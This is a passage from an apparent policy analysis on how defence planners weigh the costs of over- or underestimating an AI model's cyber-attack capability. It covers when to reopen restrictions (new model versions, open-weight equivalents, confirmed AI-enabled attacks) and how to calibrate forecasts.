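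Overestimating an AI model's capabilities wastes money, takes useful tools away from defenders and may lead rival states to speed up their own programmes. Underestimating them leaves security flaws unfixed and staff unprepared. In the invented table, restricting a weak model wastes $90 million and waiting when the model is strong wastes $100 million, so neither mistake is clearly worse. For a real force, which mistake is worse depends on the system being protected. An unnecessary precaution on a public website does little harm, but underestimating the threat to a nuclear command network could be catastrophic.

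Planners also find it hard to tell afterwards whether they chose correctly. When no attack follows, a restriction on the model may have worked or the danger may never have existed, and a force that did nothing may have been right or lucky. Satellite photographs of launch sites settled the dispute over the missile gap. The nearest equivalent for AI is a test on a realistic network with active defenders.

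Planners can use the table to estimate the value of such a test. If the chance of a strong model is 50%, patching has the lowest expected cost, at $75 million. A planner who knew for certain whether the model was strong before choosing would pay nothing half the time and $100 million the other half, for an average of $50 million. That knowledge is therefore worth up to $25 million, and a real test is worth less because it leaves some doubt. Waiting makes sense if such a test will finish soon. Otherwise, the planner will face the same choice later with little new information.

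### When to reconsider

The letter that ended the June controls lets the Commerce Department impose them again "should circumstances change", without specifying which circumstances. Before anyone has had to defend a decision, planners can write down what would make them reopen it.

A new version of the model is the most common reason to reopen the decision. Better tools for the model, a larger token budget or a serious new way around its safeguards should count too, since each changes what attackers can do. Developers may release versions too often for a full assessment each time, so planners can keep a short, fixed set of tests and agree beforehand on the score that would reopen the decision. Suppose the current version completes a force's own cyber range about 10% of the time, and planners reopen the decision after four or more successes in ten attempts. A new version that is no better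 would then have about a 1% chance of triggering a review, and one that succeeds half the time would have about an 83% chance.

An open-weight model with the same ability would undermine any restriction. In the table, restricting a strong model when anyone can download an equivalent costs $290 million, which is $90 million for the restriction plus $200 million in damage it no longer prevents. Planners can sensibly define "equivalent" as succeeding at whole attacks on a cyber range, because AISI found that open models do better on narrow tasks than on ranges. Axios reported in June that China was moving closer to a competitor to Mythos. No government can recall an open model, so the fixes have to be in place before it appears. Planners should therefore set this trigger to go off early, for example when an open model first completes any realistic range.

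Planners should reassess the risk after a confirmed attack if AI did something that kind of attacker could not previously have done. Many attackers now use AI for routine work, so another such case adds little evidence. A small criminal group that used AI to build its own zero-day exploit and stay hidden on a monitored network for weeks would add a great deal, because published tests have not measured the ability to stay hidden like this. The absence of confirmed attacks is weaker evidence, since victims may not know how the attackers got in and governments may not disclose attacks.

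Planners should record their forecasts and check them against what happens. If someone's 90% ranges are sound, the true value falls outside them about one time in ten, and two misses in the first three forecasts would happen less than 3% of the time. Misses in the same direction are especially informative. The Army's forecast for capable agents, AISI's first estimate of the doubling time and AISI's prediction about the Zero Energy range all underestimated the pace of progress, so a planner who relied on similar forecasts should shift the range towards faster progress and hold the next review sooner.
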